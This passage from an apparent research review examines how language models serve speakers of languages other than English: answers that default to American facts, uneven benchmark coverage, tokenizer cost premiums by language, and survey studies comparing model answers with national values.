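Mor-Lan and colleagues found fluent answers about the wrong country in French, and the pattern extends to other languages. Their test has 44 questions in 12 languages, all widely used on the web or backed by a state. If someone asks in Indonesian for the legal drinking age, the useful answer is Indonesia's. Across the 11 languages other than English, about 50% of responses included the American answer, although it was correct for the local country only 26% of the time.

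In most of these cases (17.5% of responses), the model gave the right local answer and added the American one, which is more an annoyance than a failure. In 6.5% of responses, it gave only the American answer. A multiple-choice exam would not reveal this problem, because the question usually names the country or the options rule out the confusion. The tendency was stronger after models were trained to follow instructions than before, so the training that makes a model more helpful in general may make it less useful to people outside the United States. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

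Speech adds another step at which a system can fail. If a speech recogniser understands 85% of requests and the language model answers 95% of those correctly, the user gets a correct answer only about 81% of the time. Accents and dialects also matter more in speech than in text. Blasi and colleagues found that systems answering spoken questions were about 10% less useful to Swahili speakers on the Tanzanian coast than to those in Kenya, a difference that a single score for Swahili would hide. They also found published speech-synthesis results for more than 630 languages, but most were only about half as good as the best English system. Those figures are five years old and the technology has improved a lot since, but they show that a language can be supported and still be served poorly.

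### Listed languages and tested languages

The number of languages developers say their models support has grown much faster than testing. Meta lists 1,600 languages for its speech recognition, far more than the tests discussed here cover.

| Test | Languages | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Global PIQA | Over 100 varieties | Choose the sensible answer |
| Requests used by Yao and colleagues | 51 | Sort translated requests |
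| Global MMLU | 42 | Answer translated exam questions |
| M-GATE | 30 | Translate there and back, spot mistakes |
| Native African requests | 16 | Sort original requests |
| MMMLU | 14, plus English | Answer translated exam questions |
| Questions used by Mor-Lan and colleagues | 12 | Answer open questions about local facts |
| MILU | 11 | Answer questions on culturally specific knowledge |

Even a broader search by Massoud and Ahmadi found that only 210 languages appear in at least one of nine benchmarks. Anthropic tells developers that Claude is capable in many languages beyond those in its table and advises them to test any language they need. This is sensible advice for a bank, but a small charity building a health line in Luo may have nobody who can design a test.

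Benchmarks also tend to leave out the languages that are hardest to serve. Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a settled spelling, a recognised standard and an authority that sets the rules, because linguists need to agree on what counts as a mistake. This excluded Kurdish, for example, which has two competing standards and two scripts. The test therefore can't detect any confusion those standards cause a model, though Kurdish speakers would still face it.

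With these gaps in mind, it is possible to divide the world roughly by first language, as of late 2026:

- About 4.3 billion people speak a language in which the strongest models come close to English on exams. This includes English, the 14 MMMLU languages and the eight Indian languages on MILU.
- About 1 billion speak a language in which models probably still lag clearly. Most of them speak African languages other than Swahili and Yoruba, and the rest speak languages such as Guarani and Assamese.
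- The remaining 3 billion speak languages for which the evidence is thinner or mixed, from Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, which models almost certainly handle well, to Javanese and Burmese, where results are much weaker.

These figures rest on commonly quoted estimates of speaker numbers and could easily be off by a few hundred million. About 1 billion people are underserved if everyone in the third group counts as served, and about 4 billion if nobody in it does. The true figure on this measure is probably much closer to 1 billion, because the third group includes most of the large European and East Asian languages that the exam leaves out.

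Even in the first group, models serve many people less well than the scores suggest. The exam uses standard written Arabic, which nobody grows up speaking, and the Hindi total includes Bhojpuri speakers. Results for Javanese and Tamil depend heavily on the test. Tamil is among the Indian languages with a high average on MILU, but Microsoft's system could automatically handle 33% of requests in Tamil, the lowest share among the 51 languages that Yao and colleagues tested.

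### Will general progress close the gap?

One view is that these problems will mostly solve themselves as models improve. In M-GATE, the average score for the lowest tier of languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 between models released in mid-2024 and mid-2026, while the top tier rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34, and at that rate it would close in early 2031, a few months before the deadline in the Gates Foundation's commitment. This projection is crude because the benchmark includes few early models and the last part of the gap may be the hardest to close.

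The gains do not seem to come only from developers preparing models for popular benchmarks. M-GATE's test sentences are private, and none of the ten languages in its lowest tier is included in MMMLU. Better reasoning seems to help in every language at once. In all 27 cases where Burkert and colleagues compared a model with and without extra reasoning, the extra reasoning improved its translations.

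The opposing view is that models improve in the languages that get attention, and languages nobody tests will stay behind. Blasi and colleagues found that the size of the economy behind a language predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of speakers did. Papers that covered more languages did not receive more citations, so researchers had little career incentive to add languages. Developers also have an incentive to work on the languages in their published tables, where customers can see the results. The World Bank likewise argues that closing the gap will require deliberate investment in text and in local AI developers.

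Some evidence suggests that targeted training still narrows the gap between languages. Yao and colleagues ran the same 51-language test on a much older type of model, which another developer had trained on examples in all 51 languages. Its gap between English and the other languages was 1.8 points, compared with 8.6 to 11.7 for the three commercial systems, although it made more errors on the requests it handled. Newer models can therefore be more accurate overall but perform less evenly across languages.

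The case for general progress looks stronger when measured by the number of people underserved. Languages such as Hausa and Amharic have tens of millions of speakers, a moderate amount of text and a growing number of tests, so models are likely to improve in them as they have in Swahili and Yoruba, at least for written questions. The case for deliberate effort is strongest for the thousands of languages with almost no text, because even a better model has little to learn from. These languages have far fewer speakers in total, and almost nobody tests them, so a model could fail in most of them without its developer knowing.

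## How many people pay more because of how models divide text?

A language model can answer nearly as well in Hindi as in English and still cost more to run in Hindi, because the same message usually takes more tokens. The people who face higher costs are therefore a different group from those whose languages have less training data or lower test scores. Japanese speakers, for example, face higher costs even though models otherwise serve them well.

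### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, learn their vocabulary by a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts from bytes, the small units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, a Russian or Arabic letter takes two, and a character in an Indian script takes three. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, describe the steps:

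1. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes.
2. The program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of text and finds the most common pair.
3. It joins that pair into a new token, adds the token to the vocabulary, and replaces the pair wherever it occurs.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary is full, at about 200,000 tokens for the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

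To split a new text, the tokenizer makes the same joins in the same order.

Most of the joins come from languages that are common in the collection. The English word "water" starts as five bytes, so four joins turn it into a single token. The word for water in Odia, a language of eastern India, has four characters that take up twelve bytes, so it needs eleven joins. Each join requires a pair that is more common across the whole collection than the other pairs available. If the collection contains little Odia, the vocabulary fills up before all eleven joins are made, and the word stays split into several tokens.

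A step before byte-pair encoding can matter even more. The software first cuts text into chunks, usually words, and no token can cross a cut. Many tokenizers keep only unbroken runs of letters together. In Nepali, many vowels are signs attached to a consonant, which computers class as marks rather than letters, so this rule splits words in the middle. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) compares two tokenizers that differ only in this rule. The letters-only version needed 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and the other needed 1.58, while English became only 2.1% less efficient. Adding more Nepali text barely helped the letters-only version. The paper finds the letters-only rule in 63% of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face.

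### Measuring the premium

Because the token premium compares a text with its English translation, researchers often measure it on FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences that professionals translated into some 200 languages.

Some studies compare tokens per word instead, which can be misleading. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) rejects this measure because the amount of meaning in a word varies between languages. One Inuktitut word, for example, can mean "They wanted to catch a walrus".

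The choice of measure can change which of two languages appears to cost more. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) divides tokens per word in 19 African languages by tokens per word in English. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the ratio is 1.35 for Hausa and 2.26 for Zulu. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compares whole translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and gets 2.15 for Hausa and 1.62 for Zulu. The two studies use different texts, but the order probably changes mainly because one Zulu word can express what takes several words in English. Somide treats the per-word ratio as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning, but only Câmara's comparison measures that.

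Premiums from different tokenizers are also hard to compare, because each tokenizer's premium is relative to its own token count for English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports a premium of only 1.07 for Marathi with Sarvam-1, a tokenizer from an Indian developer. But Sarvam-1 needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's tokenizer does. The Marathi premium is 1.25 when measured against GPT-4o's token count for English.

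The same problem weakens one of Câmara's main findings. Tucano, a tokenizer built for Portuguese, had lower premiums than six widely used tokenizers in 11 of 13 Latin-script languages from poorer regions. Câmara concludes that Tucano is cheaper for those languages. But Tucano needs over 1.5 times as many tokens for English as for Portuguese, and a high English count makes every other language's premium look low.

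### One sentence in three languages

The average English sentence in FLORES-200 takes about 26 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer. The table uses the premiums that Arimbur and colleagues measured to estimate the cost and writing time of the same sentence in Hindi and Odia. The estimates use GPT-4o's price of $10 per million output tokens and assume that the model writes 50 tokens a second.

| | English | Hindi | Odia |
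|---|---|---|---|
| Token premium | 1.00 | 1.57 | 5.01 |
| Tokens in the sentence | 26 | 41 | 131 |
| Price of writing it a million times | $261 | $410 | $1,307 |
| Time to write it once | 0.5 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Sentences that fit in a 128,000-token window | 4,906 | 3,125 | 979 |

The window is the amount of text a model can process at once. A farming adviser might fill it with weather reports, crop prices and the conversation so far. In Odia, the model would lose parts of the conversation much sooner. Newer models often have larger windows, so this matters less for short chats than for long documents.

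Better tokenizers can also make models faster. *IndicSuperTokenizer* (2025) reports a 39.5% improvement in tokens per word over Llama 4's tokenizer across English, 22 Indian languages and code, and a 44% improvement in how fast a model processes text.

### How premiums have changed since 2023

Much of the concern about token premiums dates from 2023, when Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues published *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. They found that the tokenizer behind ChatGPT and GPT-4 needed 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 3 times as many for Arabic, and up to 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you" took nine tokens. Using raw bytes instead of a learned vocabulary would not have closed the gap, because Shan needs nearly four times as many bytes as English. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) extended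 an earlier comparison of English and Japanese prices to 21 more languages and found unequal costs across them.

OpenAI then doubled its tokenizer's vocabulary for GPT-4o, and its software assigns the same tokenizer to GPT-5. Arimbur and colleagues tested the old and new tokenizers on 25 combinations of language and script from India. The median premium fell from 4.98 to 1.82, so the median excess over English shrank by 79%. The premium for Gujarati fell from 7.67 to 1.79. But the premium for Odia is still 5.01, and the premium for Santali, which has some 7 million speakers in India, rose from 12.76 to 13.72 in the language's own script.

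Figures based on older tokenizers still circulate. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (Teklehaymanot and Nejdl, 2025) covers more than 200 languages but tests only GPT-4's tokenizer, although its successor had been available for a year. The problem it describes is real but now smaller for most Indian languages.

Other developers have reduced the premiums that OpenAI left high. Sarvam's newer tokenizer has premiums between 1.21 and 2.50 in all 25 Indian combinations, including 1.43 for Odia. Somide found that Google's Gemma 4 needs about a third as many tokens per Amharic word as GPT-5. High premiums therefore partly reflect what developers choose to put in the vocabulary.

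Cheap open models can need even more extra tokens than GPT-4o for languages other than English. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 pieces of beginner Python teaching material into five languages. GPT-4o's tokenizer needed 1.56 times as many tokens for Bengali as for English, while the tokenizers of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, needed about 4.5 times as many. A school that runs such a model on its own computers to avoid fees would wait longer for answers in Bengali and need more memory. With GPT-4o, Yoruba needed the most tokens of the five languages, 2.37 times as many as English, even though it uses Latin letters. The Yoruba figure is less certain because it relies on machine translation.

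Roy and colleagues kept Python terms in English, as teachers usually do, and this lowered the premium. The premium for the longer lessons was 1.50 on average, but 1.79 for those written almost entirely in Bengali script.

### A count by cost

Multiplying these results by population gives a rough count of the people affected. The table sorts 25 widely spoken languages by their premium with the tokenizer used by GPT-4o and GPT-5. Premiums for languages of India, including Bengali and Urdu, come from Arimbur and colleagues, and the others come from Câmara. The speaker figures, in millions, are commonly quoted estimates of first-language speakers, except those for Hindi and Punjabi, which come from India's 2011 census.

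| Premium | Languages and first-language speakers (millions) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Chinese 1,300, Spanish 485, Arabic 380, Portuguese 250, Russian 145, German 80, Korean 80, French 75, Indonesian 75 | 2.9 billion |
| 1.5 to 2 | Hindi 530, Bengali 240, Japanese 124, Marathi 83, Telugu 83, Tamil 79, Urdu 78, Gujarati 58, Kannada 44, Malayalam 37, Igbo 31 | 1.4 billion |
| Above 2 | Hausa 54, Yoruba 46, Odia 38, Amharic 35, Punjabi in India 33 | 0.2 billion |

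As of late 2026, about 1.6 billion people have a first language that needs more than 1.5 times as many tokens as English with this tokenizer. About 200 million of them have one that needs more than twice as many. The census groups Bhojpuri, Awadhi and Chhattisgarhi under Hindi, but counting them separately would not change these totals, because all four languages need between 1.5 and 2 times as many tokens as English.

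Both totals are too low for the whole world, because the table and English together cover about 4.9 billion people. Smaller languages such as Somali (1.82) and Wolof (1.77) would add to the first total. The table also omits the tens of millions of Punjabi speakers in Pakistan, who use a different script. It leaves out Vietnamese, which has about 85 million speakers, because its figure looks wrong. Câmara reports a premium of 4.45 with GPT-4's tokenizer, but Petrov and colleagues report 2.45.

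Small changes in the thresholds change the totals a lot. Hindi is at 1.57, so raising the lower threshold from 1.5 to 1.6 would remove 530 million people. Lowering the upper threshold from 2 to 1.9 would add Japanese, Telugu, Malayalam, Tamil and Kannada, and nearly triple the total above it to about 570 million. The choice of text also matters, since Tamil is at 1.98 on FLORES-200 but 2.31 on the Universal Declaration.

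The choice of tokenizer matters even more. The next table applies the same speaker figures to two other tokenizers. Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek's current models split ordinary text exactly as its older V3 model did, so V3's premiums apply to them too.

| Tokenizer | Speakers above 1.5 | Speakers above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.7 billion | 2.2 billion |
| DeepSeek (2026) | 1.9 billion | 1.5 billion |
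| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 1.6 billion | 0.2 billion |

When OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the number of people whose languages need more than twice as many tokens as English fell by about 2 billion. Among recent models, that number is about seven times higher for DeepSeek than for GPT-5, mostly because DeepSeek needs two to five times as many tokens for Indian languages as for English. DeepSeek needs 16% fewer tokens for Chinese than for English, so English needs about 1.2 times as many tokens as Chinese.

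People's typing habits also affect the count. Many Hindi speakers write in Latin letters and mix in English words. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Arimbur and colleagues found a premium of only 1.28 for social media posts written this way. Someone who always typed like this would fall below the 1.5 threshold, but the table counts all 530 million Hindi speakers as above it.

### Who pays for the extra tokens

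Most chatbot users never see a bill for tokens. Under per-token billing, the developer who builds a service on the model pays. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical customer service bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about $600 a month in English, $940 in Hindi and $3,000 in Odia. The real gap could be smaller, because developers often attach long English instructions to every chat, and those cost the same whatever language the customer uses.

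The developer can pay the difference, charge customers more, switch to a cheaper model or leave Odia out. If the developer leaves Odia out, Odia speakers lose the service, but no price comparison would show that loss.

Subscribers usually pay the same monthly fee whatever language they use, so the provider bears the extra computing cost. But if the plan limits use by tokens or computing time, an Odia speaker reaches the limit sooner and gets less for the same money. Users of free plans pay nothing but may wait longer, reach limits sooner and have less room for a long document. Far fewer than 1.6 billion people therefore pay more in cash, though many of the 1.6 billion may get less for the same price.

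The extra cost is tiny for an individual. Roy and colleagues estimate that processing 1,000 short tutoring questions costs 7 cents more in Bengali than in English, and 18 cents more in Yoruba, not counting the answers. The difference matters much more to a health ministry or a phone company that serves millions of people.

Falling prices reduce the cash difference but leave the ratio unchanged. At the prices Arimbur and colleagues list for November 2026, the Odia bot would cost about $500 a month on GPT-5 mini, less than the English bot on GPT-4o. But an English-language business that made the same switch would pay about $100. Lower prices also don't reduce the number of tokens Odia text needs, so the Odia speaker still waits longer and fits less into the context window.

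Choosing a model with both cheaper tokens and a better tokenizer can save a lot of money. In one of Somide's examples, an Amharic service costs about $1.35 million a year on GPT-5 and $50,000 on Gemma 4. Gemma's price per token is about a ninth of GPT-5's, and it splits the same text into a third as many tokens. Somide adds that weak African currencies multiply the penalty, because providers charge in dollars. That burden is real but unrelated to language, since a weaker naira raises the price of English text in Lagos just as much as the price of Yoruba text.

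Developers also pay more to train models on text that divides into more tokens. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Token Tax* that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training, because one part of the computation grows with the square of a passage's length. This probably overstates the effect, because developers usually train on passages of a fixed maximum length. Twice as many tokens then means roughly twice as many passages and about twice the cost.

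### Building fairer tokenizers

Unequal training data only partly explains premiums. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers covering 97 languages. Even with the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed far more tokens than others for the same content. For seven of the languages with the highest counts, training on direct translations of English text reduced the number of tokens by only about 1%.

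Larger vocabularies generally reduced token counts but didn't significantly narrow the differences between languages. Giving each language its own vocabulary size did, cutting the variance in token counts by about 85%. Letting tokens run across the spaces between words did too, since languages differ in how many spaces they use.

*A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) applies this second idea to a single vocabulary for many languages. The tokenizer has the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's but needs 6% fewer tokens for English and about a quarter fewer for the median language of India. It needs more for German, Russian and Chinese. Its developers haven't yet evaluated a model trained with it.

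Parity-aware encoding, the method that Foroutan and colleagues propose, changes only how byte-pair encoding chooses the next join. Before each join, the program checks how many tokens each language needs for the same translated sentences. It picks the language that is worst off, then joins the most common pair in that language's text:

next language = the one with the lowest (amount of translated text / tokens it takes)

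Suppose the average sentence takes 30 tokens in English, 45 in Hindi and 120 in Odia. Ordinary byte-pair encoding would merge the most common pair of tokens overall, which is probably from English. The parity-aware version merges the most common pair in Odia, and keeps merging Odia pairs until another language needs more tokens per sentence. Other languages that contain the same pairs also need fewer tokens.

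Foroutan and colleagues tested this on 30 languages. Inequality in token counts, measured by the Gini coefficient, fell 89%, from 0.064 to 0.007, while the total number of tokens hardly changed. A compromise version that makes the first half of its joins in the ordinary way had a coefficient of 0.015.

The method needs translated sentences or a good estimate of how long each language's text should be, and it can't join pieces that an earlier rule has cut apart, such as Nepali consonants and their vowel signs. Foroutan and colleagues tested it on at most 60 languages. Developers can't simply put a new tokenizer into a finished model, because the model has learned to work with the old tokens. Most users would have to wait for new models.

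### Do more tokens lead to worse answers?

Splitting words into many pieces could also make a language harder for a model to learn. Lundin and colleagues looked for signs of this with an exam in 16 African languages and five subjects. For each of ten models and each subject, they fitted a straight line:

accuracy = a + b × (tokens per word)

The slope b was negative in all 50 cases, so languages with more tokens per word tended to score lower. The result was statistically significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word went with a score 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower. The abstract of a workshop version, *The Token Tax* (2026), makes the stronger claim that tokens per word "reliably predicts accuracy". The 50 results overlap a lot because they use the same languages and exam, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it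 seems.

The pattern doesn't show that extra tokens cause the errors, because a language with little text tends to get both a poor tokenizer and a poorly trained model. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate the two effects.

Somide found no clear link between tokens per word and GPT-4o's average score on three tests in 15 African languages (a correlation of 0.04). Amharic has by far the most tokens per word of the 15, but GPT-4o scored 59% in it, close to the middle. Wolof has relatively few, yet GPT-4o scored only 37%. Somide attributes this to the amount of training text. Lundin and colleagues' results for GPT-4o were also weak, with only one of five slopes significant and none after the correction, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. But with only 15 languages, Somide could easily have missed a moderate effect, so concluding that developers can choose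 a tokenizer on cost alone goes too far.

Foroutan and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, which changed the tokenizer but kept the training text the same. They trained small models with ordinary and parity-aware tokenizers and tested them in 22 languages. With the compromise version of the parity-aware tokenizer, average scores rose slightly in 14 languages and fell slightly in 6, mostly by less than the margin of error. This suggests that fairer splitting neither harms quality nor does much to improve it. The test is weak, though, because the models were only a little better than guessing in many languages and the ordinary tokenizer already split text fairly evenly across languages.

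Poor answers therefore seem more likely to come from too little training text than from too many tokens, and a count of people who pay more can't replace a count of people who get poor answers. Wolof's premium with GPT-5's tokenizer is 1.77, which is lower than Tamil's. A cost threshold of 2 would class Wolof speakers as served, even though GPT-4o scores low in Wolof.

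## Whose values do model answers resemble?

Researchers study whose outlook a model's answers resemble by giving the model questionnaires that pollsters have already given to people, then comparing the results country by country. Test scores and token counts don't measure whether an answer fits the outlook of its reader, such as the grieving man in Texas who wanted a religious reply.

### How to survey a model

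Most of these studies use the World Values Survey (WVS), which academics have run in waves since 1981. Its questions cover religion, family, politics, trust, work and morality. Interviewers mostly visit people at home, and each national sample represents the country's adults. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) had usable answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries for the latest completed wave (2017 to 2022).

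Surveying a model takes four steps:

1. Researchers choose questions that make sense for a program. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, for example, left out questions about the respondent's own health and neighbourhood.
2. They add instructions about the format, such as replying only with a number, because models otherwise tend to discuss the question or explain that they have no opinions.
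3. They collect the answers. Some researchers ask each question many times and count how often each option comes up. Others read off the probability the model gives each option, or have the model write out a percentage for each.
4. They turn the answers into numbers and measure how far these are from each country's results.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, developed an early version of this method at Anthropic. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the WVS and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international polls. For each question, they compared the probabilities that one Anthropic model gave the options with the share of people in a country who chose each option:

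similarity = average over all questions of (1 − Jensen-Shannon distance)

With logarithms to base 2, this distance is 0 if the model and the country divide their answers identically and 1 if they have no answer in common. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, whereas 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the similarity on this question is about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia, so the model is closer to Americans but still not very close to them.

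Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

### Two axes and ten questions

Several later studies place models on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from ten WVS questions. The table lists these questions and draws on *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026).

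| Axis | Low end | High end | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Survival: security comes first | Self-expression: tolerance and participation matter more | Happiness; trust in other people; signing petitions; whether homosexuality is justifiable; whether order and stable prices matter more than free speech and a say in government |
| Vertical | Traditional | Secular-rational | Importance of God; whether abortion is justifiable; national pride; respect for authority; whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination |

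To place a respondent on the map, researchers first put the ten answers on a common scale by subtracting the average answer and dividing by the typical spread. They then combine the answers using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that capture most of the differences between people. The first two of these sums, slightly rescaled, are the coordinates:

x = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

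y = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

A country's position is the average for its respondents. The value distance between a model and a country is the length of a straight line between them:

distance = √((difference in x)² + (difference in y)²)

A model at (3, 0.5) is √(3.5² + 1.5²), or about 3.8 units, from a country at (−0.5, −1). The two components explain only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two countries can share a position on the map even though their people answer many questions differently.

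### Five GPT models and 107 countries

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study to use this map, and its journal version (2024) added newer models. The researchers asked five OpenAI models the ten questions in English, after telling them, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". For all but GPT-3, they repeated this with nine other wordings, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", and averaged the results. The human answers came from the WVS and its European counterpart, and covered 107 countries and territories.

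Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, telling a model to answer as someone from a named country or culture would. They repeated every question 107 times, each time telling the model that it was born and lived in a particular place.

| Model | Nearest countries by default | Average distance by default | Average distance with cultural prompting | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
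| GPT-3 | Not listed | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sweden, Norway | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | New Zealand, Australia | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Netherlands, Switzerland | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | Finland, Andorra | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

By default, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. Jordan was the farthest country for each of the last four models in the table.

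Cultural prompting improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries with the three later models, but this percentage does not measure the size of the improvement. With GPT-3, prompting helped in four out of five countries but reduced the average distance by only about a tenth, while with GPT-4o it helped in fewer countries but reduced the distance by a third. Results also varied a lot by country. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a Jordanian reduced its distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but telling it to answer as a Finn increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43.

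The default instruction is also ambiguous. An accurate estimate of how the average human being would answer should fall near the middle of the map, well away from Finland. The models' positions may therefore reflect inaccurate estimates as much as any leaning of their own.

### Similarity to WEIRD countries

Atari and colleagues asked a GPT model to list ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", and it mostly gave personal traits rather than family or social roles. People in WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) also tend to answer this way, and psychologists have studied these societies far more than others.

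Their main test used many more questions than the map does. They asked the model each WVS question 1,000 times to imitate a national sample, and kept 262 variables. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

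Atari and colleagues also found that the model's answers tended to match a country's less closely the more culturally distant it was from the United States. The correlation across 49 countries was −0.70, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in the match. Part of this correlation arises because the measure of cultural distance is based on earlier WVS answers. The match correlated even more strongly with national income per person and the UN's Human Development Index (0.85 for each).

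On some combinations of questions, the model's answers were unlike those of any country. Its answers are most similar to those from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries, but that doesn't mean they match a typical American's.

Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that the team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, with largely unchanged results. The interview includes no figures.

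### Tests of newer models

These studies tested GPT models that are now old, but later tests found similar patterns in other companies' models. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) put 63 questions to ten models from the United States, France and China in 11 languages, and collected 332,640 answers. Of the 11 countries compared, the models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics but progressive ones on issues such as social tolerance.

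Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 WVS questions. Each model wrote out a percentage for every option. The researchers then worked out how many steps along the answer scale these percentages would have to move, on average, to match a country's:

alignment = average over all questions of (1 − steps / (number of options − 1))

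DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States, 0.895 for Chile and 0.786 for Egypt. On a question with four options, the model's answers are about a third of an option away from Americans' answers and about two thirds of an option away from Egyptians'.

DeepSeek-R1's answers are almost as close to Chile's as to those of the United States. To explain this, Liu and colleagues also score the average answers of all the countries surveyed, which match Chile even better than the model's do. Chile's opinions are close to the world average, so almost any moderate set of answers will score well there. The model matches the United States about as well as the world average does, some rich countries better, and most countries worse.

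| Study | Model | Questions | Nearest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and colleagues | GPT | 262 variables | United States, Uruguay | Ethiopia, Pakistan, Kyrgyzstan |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 10 | Finland, Andorra, Netherlands | Jordan, Libya, Ghana |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 144 | United States, Chile, Slovakia | Egypt, Myanmar, Libya |

In July 2026 The Economist published *AI models' values are very different from most people's*, a survey of 25 leading models (cited in Condensed concepts, *Measuring the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models*). On a map of values, most of the models were in the secular and self-expression area, though they were some distance from one another.

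### Does it matter where a model comes from?

A developer's home country is a poor predictor of its models' answers. China is among the six countries that DeepSeek-R1 matched worst, although a Chinese company built it. According to Tunguz's (2026) summary of The Economist's results, DeepSeek-R1's answers are very similar to GPT-4o's but very different from those of the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash. Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen also give similar answers.

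Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, had five American and five Chinese models answer as people from 20 countries. They used a different questionnaire, by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, and allowed for the problem that Liu and colleagues found with Chile by calculating a ratio:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average / models' distance from the country

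A ratio of 1 means the models did no better than always giving the global average. The United States scored 1.99 and China 0.87, and 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1. The Chinese models imitated Americans better than the American models did. However, these ratios may not be reliable. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that Hofstede's published scores include an undisclosed constant, which makes it impossible to compare absolute values.

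Some models do reflect the country where they were built. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) tested Chinese models with statements from debates instead of survey questions. Qwen's answers were close to Chinese values on every dimension, though DeepSeek's resembled American values on how far people should accept hierarchy. A Russian news report, *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* (Герцен, 2026), describes a study in which two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, reproduced the Russian context more accurately than other models. The report attributes this to the final stages of training, which their developers carry out in Russia. Local training can therefore probably change a model's answers, but building a model in a country does not guarantee that its answers will resemble that country's values.

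### Asking for a different country's answers

The wording of a cultural prompt has a large effect on how closely a model's answers match a country's values. Wedgwood and colleagues asked four recent models 101 WVS questions about the values of 13 countries, with Canada represented by its French speakers. They tried asking in the local language, mentioning that the user came from the country, telling the model to answer as a person from there, and asking it to predict what such a person would say. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the national sample, compared with asking in English and naming no country. Negative figures mean the answers moved further away.

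| Model | Local language only | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

These gains look small partly because the method compares a single model answer with the varied answers of a country's people. If half of them choose option 1 and half choose option 2, no single answer can match them, so the gap could never shrink to zero. The second column should still worry developers, because it is the closest to ordinary use. A Kenyan who mentions where she lives gets answers only slightly closer to Kenyan opinion or, with Qwen, slightly further from it.

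Prediction probably works best because models encode more about national differences than their default answers show. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined how three open models represent 43 countries internally. Countries with similar representations tended to have similar World Values Survey answers, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.52, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance.

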